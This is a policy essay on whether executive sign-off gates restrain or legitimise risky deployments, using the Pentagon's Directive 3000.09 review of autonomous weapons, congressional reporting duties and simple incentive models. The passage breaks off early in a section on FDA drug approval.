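# Do Executive Sign-off Requirements Restrain AI Deployment or License It?

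## What a sign-off gate is and how it can restrain or legitimise

A sign-off gate is a rule that a project may not proceed until a named senior person or body approves it. Governments require this approval for new medicines, nuclear reactors and some weapons, and several AI companies require it in their own policies for releasing models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly rejects drugs, while the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons has no publicly known refusal. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, and that officials later declined to discuss particular weapons.

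A sign-off gate can stop projects before anyone submits them for approval, and a senior official's signature can get a project past people who would otherwise have resisted it. To judge a gate, we therefore need to know how it is designed and what would have happened without it. Without that information, it is premature to conclude that the FDA's gate works and the Pentagon's does not.

### The parts of a gate

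The Pentagon's gate is a convenient example because its rules are public, but its decisions are not. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes in detail. The department last updated the directive in January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 orders a rewrite.

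A sign-off gate applies only to projects that meet its trigger, so even a strict review restrains little if the trigger is narrow. The directive's trigger is, roughly, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that non-lethal systems and weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from the senior review, and that the directive does not cover research, prototyping or experiments. The senior review takes place once before formal development and again before fielding.

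The criterion is the standard that the project must meet. The directive asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and every kind of war. A gate's criterion is vague if informed people can disagree about whether the same facts meet it. Vagueness is separate from how much a criterion demands, since a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour is precise but restrains almost nobody.

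The next question is what evidence the approving officials must see and who has to produce it. The directive calls for tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. If the developer must show that a product is safe, the project waits until the gap is filled, but if an objector must show that it is dangerous, the project goes ahead despite the gap.

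The certifier is the person or body whose approval the gate requires. In the Pentagon's case, three senior officials must approve a weapon before development and three must approve it before fielding, with two of the same officials involved at both stages. A certifier may have a stake in the project, like a chief executive approving the company's own product, or may be an outsider who gains nothing from a launch.

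Most gates also allow a waiver, which is formal permission to skip the gate or one of its requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may grant one for "urgent military need", another phrase on which informed people can disagree. The last part of a gate is the consequence for a project that proceeds without approval, and for a certifier who approves something that then fails. Rule-writers tend to spell out the consequence for the project. The consequence for the certifier matters a great deal, but it often depends on courts, inquiries and superiors.

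### Two hypotheses and what they predict

One hypothesis is that gates restrain projects by causing them to stop, slow down or become safer. The rival hypothesis is that gates legitimise projects, which go ahead more easily because approval spreads the blame, reassures doubters or gives legal protection.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has been read both as restraining them and as legitimising them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised review might sound like more regulation but was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now knew what they had to satisfy. Horowitz, who supports the directive, similarly says that putting weapons through the review can "increase trust and confidence among warfighters" who might otherwise hesitate to use them. But he also recalls that many people inside the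 department wrongly believed the old directive banned autonomous weapons outright, and argues that such myths still hold development back. He is only one insider, and he wants the military to adopt these weapons faster, but his account describes a single gate restraining some projects through misunderstanding while easing others through approval. The hypotheses differ on which effect is larger in a given gate. A gate may also have neither effect and only add paperwork.

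The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what an observer should find.

| What to look at | If the gate mainly restrains | If the gate mainly legitimises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Certifiers refuse some projects, or developers withdraw those they expect to fail | Certifiers refuse almost nothing, and developers withdraw almost nothing |
| Delays | Riskier projects wait longer, until missing evidence arrives | Approval arrives in time for the planned launch, whatever the risk |
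| Redesigns | Developers change the product or limit its use | Developers change the documents |
| Waivers | Officials grant few, for stated reasons and a limited time | Officials grant them whenever the gate would bite |
| After a failure | Signers answer for their decision | Signers point to the approval as proof of due care |

Some of these observations are better evidence of restraint than others. Delay is weak evidence because an understaffed office delays safe and unsafe projects alike. Waivers are ambiguous. Frequent requests suggest that the requirement has force, since nobody would ask to skip a gate that every project passes, but frequent approvals suggest that it loses that force when someone important objects. Redesigns are stronger evidence, provided that the product itself has changed. The treatment of signers after a failure may be the strongest evidence, but serious failures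 are rare, so a gate can operate for decades before anyone learns what consequences signers face.

### A simple model of signing

Why would a careful official approve a project that looks too risky? A small model helps to show the mechanism. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any real official behaves. Suppose that a certifier signs when

b > p × d × L

where b is the certifier's personal benefit from letting the project proceed, p the chance of a serious failure, d the chance that someone holds the failure against the signer, and L the signer's loss in that event. Let b be 1, p be 0.02 and L be 100.

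If a project falls short of what the criterion's drafters had in mind, a sharp criterion puts the shortfall on record, and d might be 0.8. The certifier's expected loss from signing is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6, more than the benefit of 1, so the certifier refuses. If the criterion is vague, the certifier can argue afterwards that the risk seemed acceptable at the time, and d might be 0.2. The expected loss falls to 0.4 and the certifier signs, even though the project is just as dangerous. The certifier refuses any project with a failure risk above 1.25% under the sharp criterion, but tolerates risks up to 5% under the vague one.

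The argument against vague criteria is weak where it assumes that vagueness lowers d, which is not always true. After a disaster almost any risk looks unacceptable, so a hostile prosecutor or committee may find it easier to use a loose word such as "acceptable" against a signer than a numerical limit. A precise criterion protects the signer of any project that meets it, because the signer followed the rule, and d drops close to zero even if the rule was bad. The argument therefore depends on who interprets the criteria after the failure. Vagueness protects the signer when the people who judge the signature wanted the project, or when nobody judges it.

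Adding more signers also has an uncertain effect. If three certifiers must approve and each expects to bear only a third of the loss, the expected loss under the sharp criterion drops from 1.6 to about 0.53 each, and all three sign a project that any one of them would have refused alone. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) summarises earlier research on organisations that found the opposite effect: requiring several decisions in series makes the approval of bad projects less likely and the rejection of good ones more likely. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether each reviewer decides independently. Three officials who each expect the others to have checked act more like a single reviewer who bears only a third of the loss.

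### When vagueness makes people more careful

Legal rules often use words like "reasonable", so people must choose how to behave before they know where a court will draw the line. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), shows mathematically that this uncertainty can push people towards too little care or towards more care than society would want. This law and economics argument directly challenges the idea that vague standards let people off. The usual reference for it is a later paper, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

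Its example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Let x be the amount of fire risk that the railway chooses, H(x) the expected damage, and F(x) the chance that a court later finds x too high. If a railway that loses in court pays for the whole damage, its expected bill is F(x) × H(x). Let x* be the socially best level, where a little more safety costs exactly as much as it saves. At that point, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is

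[1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*) − F′(x*) × H(x*)

where the primes mark rates of change. The first part is the temptation: the railway may escape liability, so it does not feel the full harm of extra risk. The second part is the fear: extra risk raises the chance of having to pay for everything. When the fear outweighs the temptation, the railway takes more care than it should.

Invented figures can illustrate the fear. Suppose the expected damage is 100 and the railway has a 50% chance of liability, so its expected bill is 50. Another spark arrester costs 3 and reduces the damage by only 2, so it is not worthwhile for society. But if it also lowers the chance of liability to 46%, the expected bill falls to 0.46 × 98, or about 45. The railway buys the arrester because it saves almost 5 by spending 3.

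That result depends on a penalty that jumps as soon as care falls below the legal standard. If courts charge a careless railway only for the damage beyond what a compliant one would have caused, a slight breach costs almost nothing, so fear of one no longer encourages extra care and uncertainty leads only to too little care. Calfee and Craswell also find that risk aversion strengthens the push towards extra care. Another finding is that too little care is most likely in very dangerous activities, where the best policy is to reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero, because the expected damage at that point is small and avoiding liability for it is worth little. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that more uncertainty hurts firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement.

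The same vague criterion can make developers more careful and certifiers more lenient, because they have different options. Like Calfee and Craswell's railway, which can choose any degree of care, the developer who prepares a project can add another test, another safeguard or a narrower use. A certifier can only sign or refuse, with no way to sign a little more safely. Calfee and Craswell observe in a footnote that overcompliance was "meaningless" in older models where people had only two options, such as to murder or not to murder.

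Uncertainty, then, is most likely to make people careful when extra precautions visibly improve the chance of approval or of escaping blame, a small shortfall carries a large penalty, and someone outside the project enforces that penalty. The signing model describes the opposite setting, where the signer can only approve or refuse, failures are rare and hard to trace, and the signer gains from the launch. Many real certifiers can also approve with conditions or send the project back for more tests, which brings their situation closer to the railway case.

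### Who gives the criterion its meaning

Both models assume that a vague criterion has a true meaning which an outsider will eventually enforce. The sociologist Lauren Edelman questioned that assumption in a 1992 article on US civil rights law. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts, the law banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what the word meant and measure their own compliance. Edelman argued that they responded with symbolic compliance, creating visible structures, such as special offices and written procedures, that signalled obedience whether or not they changed who got hired. Even without bad faith, developers facing a sign-off gate may likewise set the working definition of "acceptable" long before a certifier applies it and finds that their projects meet the standard. An outside judge who later looks for a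 benchmark may find only the industry's own habits, in which case the fear that drives Calfee and Craswell's railway never arises.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a similar argument about evidence. Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes auditing as "rituals of verification". Auditors often check whether an organisation has systems of control, because systems leave records, and say much less about whether the underlying work is any good, yet their checks still reassure people. At a sign-off gate, the equivalent would be a file that shows every committee met and every form is complete but contains little about how the product behaves. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) reviews criticisms of the thesis, including how such effects persist and change, and answers them with a later model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which the demand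 for records shapes the organisation that keeps them. Power's argument is a reason to be careful about what counts as evidence of restraint, but it doesn't prove that reviews are empty, because a test report is also paperwork and a good one can stop a launch.

### Why refusal rates mislead

Developers consider how the certifier is likely to respond when they decide what to submit, so counting refusals, the most obvious way to measure a gate's effect, can be misleading.

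Suppose that developers plan 100 projects, of which 30 are unsafe. If the certifier is known to be strict, developers self-screen, meaning that they drop or change projects they expect it to refuse. They do this with 25 of the unsafe projects and submit the other 75 projects. The certifier refuses the 5 unsafe ones, a refusal rate of about 7%, so the gate has stopped all 30 unsafe projects. If the certifier is known to be lax, developers submit all 100 projects and it refuses 7 unsafe ones. The refusal rate is again 7%, but 23 unsafe projects go ahead.

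Carpenter and Ting modelled this problem formally. In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run costly tests whose results everyone sees. It then submits the product or gives up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company. Companies with the best private information and early results tend to submit first, while weaker ones keep testing or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products this way but cannot screen out those just below its standard. This makes the refusal rate even more misleading, because the 5 unsafe projects that still reach the strict certifier are likely to be close calls. If the certifier misses 2 of them, the refusal rate falls to 4%, and the strict gate looks more lenient than the lax one although it has stopped four times as many unsafe projects.

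Some evidence suggests that submissions follow this logic. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts that mistaken approvals will come disproportionately from large firms when testing is short and from smaller firms when it is long. They tested their predictions on about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs and found consistent support. The data are observational and concern which companies' products are approved by mistake, so the number of projects that developers abandon out of fear can only be inferred.

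The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government requests for surveillance, provides rarer evidence of what happens before a recorded decision. It approved over 99% of submissions a year, as Lawfare noted in 2013, but that figure understates the court's influence because it leaves out changes made before the decision. In FISC's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, presiding judge Reggie Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had involved substantive changes after the court inquired or acted. The government had also altered or withheld other applications before final submission, often after hearing that a judge would probably not approve them.

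Those figures do not prove that the court was strict. The court compiled them itself, over three months, in response to public criticism, and it counted changes to the surveillance powers it granted together with changes to the information the government supplied. Narrower powers are a form of restraint, and fuller information may be too if it exposed a weakness, but the added information may only have made the file easier to sign.

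## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

Unlike the surveillance court, the Pentagon has not published how many autonomous weapons it has approved, changed or rejected. Outsiders have to judge its senior review from the text of Directive 3000.09, a few remarks by officials and the reports that Congress has demanded. The directive's text is most informative about which weapons require senior review.

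### Which weapons need the extra review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has already chosen. A missile fired at a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, because the formation is a specific target group. A missile sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

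Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first directive in 2012, thinks this definition captures the core of what an autonomous weapon is. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the revision, he calls it the most significant clarification in the new text (Scharre, 2023).

The line is still unclear in places. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that will likely leave only the chosen targets in view when the seeker switches on. The same hardware can fall on either side of the line, depending on how the department intends to use it. Commanders need senior approval to later use a weapon outside its exempt role. This makes it harder to declare a limited use and then go beyond it, but only the department enforces the rule.

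The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or unguided munitions. Among the weapons that it does cover, four kinds skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons, supervised by an operator, that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target only equipment
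- autonomous weapons, supervised by an operator, that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and target only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Scharre points out that, unlike the exemption for defending bases and crewed ships, it is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave an example in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. A robot dog that carries supplies could be given an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval, and could then fight an enemy tank formation it happened to wander near. The exemption allows only equipment to be targeted, but tanks usually have people inside.

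The department also dropped the condition that a weapon defending a base must be in the same place as its human supervisors. Scharre explains that the old condition let someone nearby shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The weapon may now keep firing if an enemy cuts the network and its remote supervisor can no longer see it. Breaking Defense notes that this could save lives when an attacker jams communications, or kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

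Other changes in 2023 brought more weapons under the review. A weapon that has an autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer applies. Human Rights Watch, which criticises the directive as a whole, accepts that this requirement could address an old complaint about armed drones, which escaped proper review because they first flew as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

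Procurement staff must also now record why an exempt weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Scharre says that nothing in the procurement process previously forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. A weapon could therefore have missed the review during the first ten years because nobody asked.

The first review comes before "formal development", which usually begins after engineers complete a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, a term that includes the operational use of prototypes, so a military service cannot avoid this review by calling a weapon an experiment while sending it into combat.

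### What the officials must verify

Before a weapon can be developed, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. It needs a second unanimous approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official. A working group from the department's policy, procurement, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff supports them. Everyone who takes part in either review works for the federal government.

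The officials have seven items to verify at each review, which overlap as follows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
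| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
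| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate (one item) and the controls are easy to understand (another) |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Some items have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the legal review is complete. The testing requirement is less clear, because officials must verify before fielding that tests "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability, but the list doesn't include a score that the weapon must reach. When the Department of Defense announced the directive, it described a stricter check, that the weapon "has demonstrated appropriate performance". The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help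 settle how safe a weapon must be. Such thresholds could make part of the review a precise test, but the directive itself contains none.

The requirement to minimise failures is also weak. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that it does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging a target. The definition of an unintended attack includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Both definitions depend on what counts as acceptable, so they do not give a certifier a clear limit on failures.

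In 2012 the department wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. Since 2023 testing and training need only provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement and Human Rights Watch also criticises. The new wording may be more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that complex software never fails, but it lets the certifiers decide how much confidence is enough. The old text limited only how long an attack could last, and the revision tightened this by also limiting where it can take place. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography, which is the closest to a hard limit of any requirement on the list.

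### Why "appropriate" stayed flexible

The 2018 government white paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term argued that the right level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon. One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. Its crew normally controls it directly, but if more missiles approach than a person can track, an operator can switch it to automatic. People exercise judgment when they order the ship protected and when they switch the gun to automatic. Requiring a person to approve each shot would disable the gun in the kind of attack the Navy bought it to stop.

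Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to find its own target after launch and that nobody can recall. He thinks this weapon also leaves room for human judgment, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would encounter many kinds of targets and surroundings. He expects the tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission unless there are large advances in AI.

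Diplomacy is another reason for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control", the wording that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots prefers. According to Horowitz, that wording implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. Scharre describes the American phrase as a centrepiece of the country's position at the United Nations, so changing it in this internal directive would have had consequences abroad.

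These are good reasons to reject a single fixed level of human judgment for every weapon, but they do not explain why the department has not defined "appropriate" separately for, say, ship defence and ground vehicles. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. On Horowitz's reading, an informed human decision before the use of force can be enough. Almost any weapon that a commander deliberately sends into action could meet that standard, so the standard alone would seldom give a certifier grounds to refuse. A refusal would more likely rest on the test results or the limits of time and area.

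### How the waiver works

Any one of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used "and" to join the three approvers at that time in its list of who could ask. The current text uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that the officials need not agree. In theory, an official who cannot persuade the other two to approve a weapon can now ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass them.

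The 2012 waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 clause contains no such exception. Legal reviews and weapons testing are still required under a waiver, because they also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover. A waiver does remove the whole senior review, in which three senior officials confirm that lawyers and testers have done their work and that the weapon meets the other requirements. Scharre describes the clause as an escape from the entire approval process. The clause does not define urgency or set a date by which a waived weapon must return for review.

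### The public record

Breaking Defense, which had received the 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, later offered two possible explanations: no programme had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or one had and the Deputy Secretary had waived the review. Scharre's remark about procurement suggests a third, that a weapon qualified but nobody asked. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of target selection to avoid triggering the review. Such self-screening would count as restraint if it changed the weapon and not just its description.

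The senior review may also have had no programmes to consider. Even in early 2023, the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still experimental. The directive does not regulate experiments, so these projects would not have needed review, however strict the process was.

By the end of the directive's first decade, still no weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing quoted by Human Rights Watch. The briefing was first issued in 2019 and updated in November 2022.

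Officials became less forthcoming after the new directive took effect on January 25, 2023. Five days later, campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any weapon had been reviewed under the old directive. The official said the department was constantly discussing whether weapons "maybe should or should not be reviewed", but declined to comment on individual systems. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process". The expert indicated that the details were classified and said the department was putting the new directive's rigour into practice.

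This passing remark by an unnamed person is the closest officials have come to disclosing that the review is in use. It doesn't establish whether any weapon had been submitted or what the certifiers decided. The change from "none" in 2019 to a refusal to comment is consistent with the first weapons being submitted after the revision, but a new press policy could also explain it.

No later official statement appears to have gone further. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or already had lethal autonomous weapons. The military's plans for such systems have meanwhile grown. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on guidance for setting up a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed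 two months earlier. Because outsiders don't know how many weapons the certifiers have considered, they can infer little from the absence of known refusals about how strict the certifiers are.

### Restraint through misunderstanding

Critics and supporters of the directive agree that it bans no weapon. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense. Horowitz told reporters much the same in 2023, when he directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for the review. The two sides disagree about whether a review that can approve any weapon does any good.

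Human Rights Watch thinks the review does too little. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that operate without meaningful human control, and it regards the waiver and the undefined terms as loopholes. Its evidence comes almost entirely from the policy's wording, which shows what officials are allowed to do but not what they have done. The loopholes do no harm if nobody uses them, but outsiders cannot find out whether officials do, because the department does not say. For that reason, Human Rights Watch also wants the reviews to be transparent.

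Several analysts who read the 2023 text thought it would make approval easier, mostly because of its procedures. Breaking Defense reports Scharre as saying that under the old directive, developers knew they needed approval but not what to do or whom to ask. The new version names the office that receives requests, provides a flow chart and offers the working group's advice on whether a weapon needs the review. Clear instructions could also make the review stricter, since weapons that previously went unreviewed may now reach it. The analysts' prediction depends on how many developers had been holding back because they did not know how to apply.

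Horowitz believes that many had. He calls the review a "simple checklist" of existing rules that any weapon should be able to satisfy. If that is literally true, the review itself does little to restrain deployment, because a weapon that failed it would also have failed the ordinary tests or legal review. The senior review adds a second look from senior leaders and the trust among troops that he values. That trust is deserved if the tests were demanding, and it becomes a problem only when people take the three signatures as proof of more than the evidence supports.

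People mistakenly believed that the old directive banned autonomous weapons, and even insiders who knew better had no clear way to apply for approval. If Horowitz is right that fear of bureaucracy held projects back, the review may have restrained development most when people understood it least. The criterion cannot explain any difference in restraint between the old and new directives, because both use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." People were instead unsure whether they could apply at all. Unlike the railway, which responds to a vague standard by taking more care, a developer who believes in a ban abandons the project or never starts it.

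There are reasons to doubt how much misunderstanding explains. Horowitz names no programme that stalled because of it, and he describes other changes over the same decade. AI improved enough to make some of these weapons feasible, and the war in Ukraine showed their value when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. These changes would have brought more projects to senior review even if everyone had understood the requirement. But the misunderstanding was still common in 2025, two years after the revision. Horowitz complains that senior defence leaders continued to cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that the directive does not contain.

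If misunderstanding did hold weapons back, it was a poor way to manage risk. It stopped safe and dangerous ideas alike, whereas a strict certifier mainly leads developers to hold back unsafe projects. It also gave nobody a reason to run more tests, and it could end as soon as someone explained the rules. People who think all such weapons are premature might still have welcomed the delay.

### The legal review of new weapons

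A separate legal check covers many more weapons than the senior review does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, autonomous or not, would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each government chooses its own reviewers. The treaty does not require them to publish their findings, and it creates no international body to check them. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a minority have publicly described a standing review procedure. Refusals and redesigns seldom become public, so their number is as uncertain as the number of refusals at the Pentagon's senior review.

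The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense requires the military services and other buying agencies to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, including those exempt from the senior review. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The department's General Counsel also takes part for weapons that go to the senior officials.

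The legal review is required in more cases than the senior review, and lawyers do the certifying. They have less of a stake in a weapon than the people who build and buy it, though they work for the same department. The review applies both precise and vague standards. Some treaties ban whole types of weapon, but the law of war also prohibits attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and informed people often disagree about what is excessive. Legality also depends heavily on the planned use, since a weapon that would be unlawful in a crowded city may be lawful against ships at sea.

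Horowitz says that an autonomous weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail the legal review. He also finds it easier to imagine proof that software can accurately identify enemy ships or planes than proof that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. If lawyers required proof that the software could identify combatants before approving a weapon that targets people, the developer would have to provide it, and the legal review could stop a weapon that met the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment. Horowitz gives no example of a weapon that lawyers have stopped.

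### What Congress has asked to see

Congress has not banned autonomous weapons or given itself a veto over them. It has used the annual defence authorisation acts, the laws that set policy for the military, to learn more about how the department uses its gate. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties:

- The 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain it.
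- The 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
- The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

Without reports to Congress, officials could rewrite the rules, approve weapons in secret or skip the review without anyone outside the Pentagon noticing. The notice of waivers may matter most to individual officials, because a Deputy Secretary who knows that members of Congress will learn of a waiver has more reason to make sure the need is urgent. The effect depends on whether the committees object to what they read, and the public may never learn what the reports contain. The duty to report changes should also apply to the rewrite of the directive that the President ordered in June 2026.

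The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to the Arms Control Association, it also requires that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, keep records of how it selected its targets, and comply with the law and department policy.

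These requirements would make the criterion much more precise, because an engineer can check whether a weapon has a way to end an attack. They could also rule out weapons that meet the criterion today. Horowitz's hypothetical missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, would be hard to reconcile with a duty to include methods of intervention or termination, unless lawmakers or the department interpreted that duty loosely.

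The committee would also write the existing senior review into law, so that the department could no longer abolish it by revising its own directive. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Certifiers and their critics now have little evidence about how approved weapons behave, and the repository could correct that one weakness of the present review. The same draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was not trying to discourage autonomous weapons.

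The draft would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee did not propose the cut, but it would make the office's job under the draft harder. With a third of its budget, the office could delay weapons while they waited for tests, or it could test them less thoroughly and leave certifiers with less evidence when they sign.

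The bill stalled in both chambers over objections unrelated to its rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a procedural vote to open debate in the House failed on June 30. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier because they opposed the war in Iran.

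Congress does not appear to have finished the bill by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, which collects the bill's documents, lists no text agreed with the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still refers to the authorisation act by its Senate bill number. Neither proves that the bill was still pending. Unless the bill becomes law with the Senate's provisions intact, the department can still decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and change the review when it rewrites the directive.

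## Drug and device approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

US drug law requires a company that wants to sell a new medicine to give the FDA "substantial evidence" that it works. That phrase is as loose as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and informed people could disagree about how much evidence it requires. The FDA is still able to refuse applications every year because it turned the phrase into a demand for particular kinds of trial, and because a company that does not supply them may not sell the drug.

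### How "substantial evidence" became a test

Under a 1938 law, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were weak and prevented automatic approval by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

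Congress reversed the default that year, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA does nothing, and selling it anyway is a federal offence. Companies must also prove that a drug works, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The law specifies little else about how approval should operate, as a former FDA official explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), and for decades courts let the agency fill in the detail. FDA rules from 1970 require a valid comparison, for example with patients on a placebo, and steps to limit bias in assigning patients and measuring results. The Supreme Court endorsed those rules in 1973.

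For most drugs the FDA long expected two such trials. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce results that good by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. A useless drug then has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Since 1997 the law has also allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence. These figures cover only the chance of passing by luck, and the agency must still judge whether a drug's benefit is large enough to justify its side effects.

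The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 such products ineffective, an unusually direct measure of what a weaker approval standard lets through.

The "substantial evidence" test has been less secure since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A court could now decide for itself what the test requires.

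### One application, from trial design to decision

Suppose a company has a new drug for heart failure. Before giving it to anyone, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal data and a plan for the first trial, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company then runs small trials to look for side effects and find a suitable dose.

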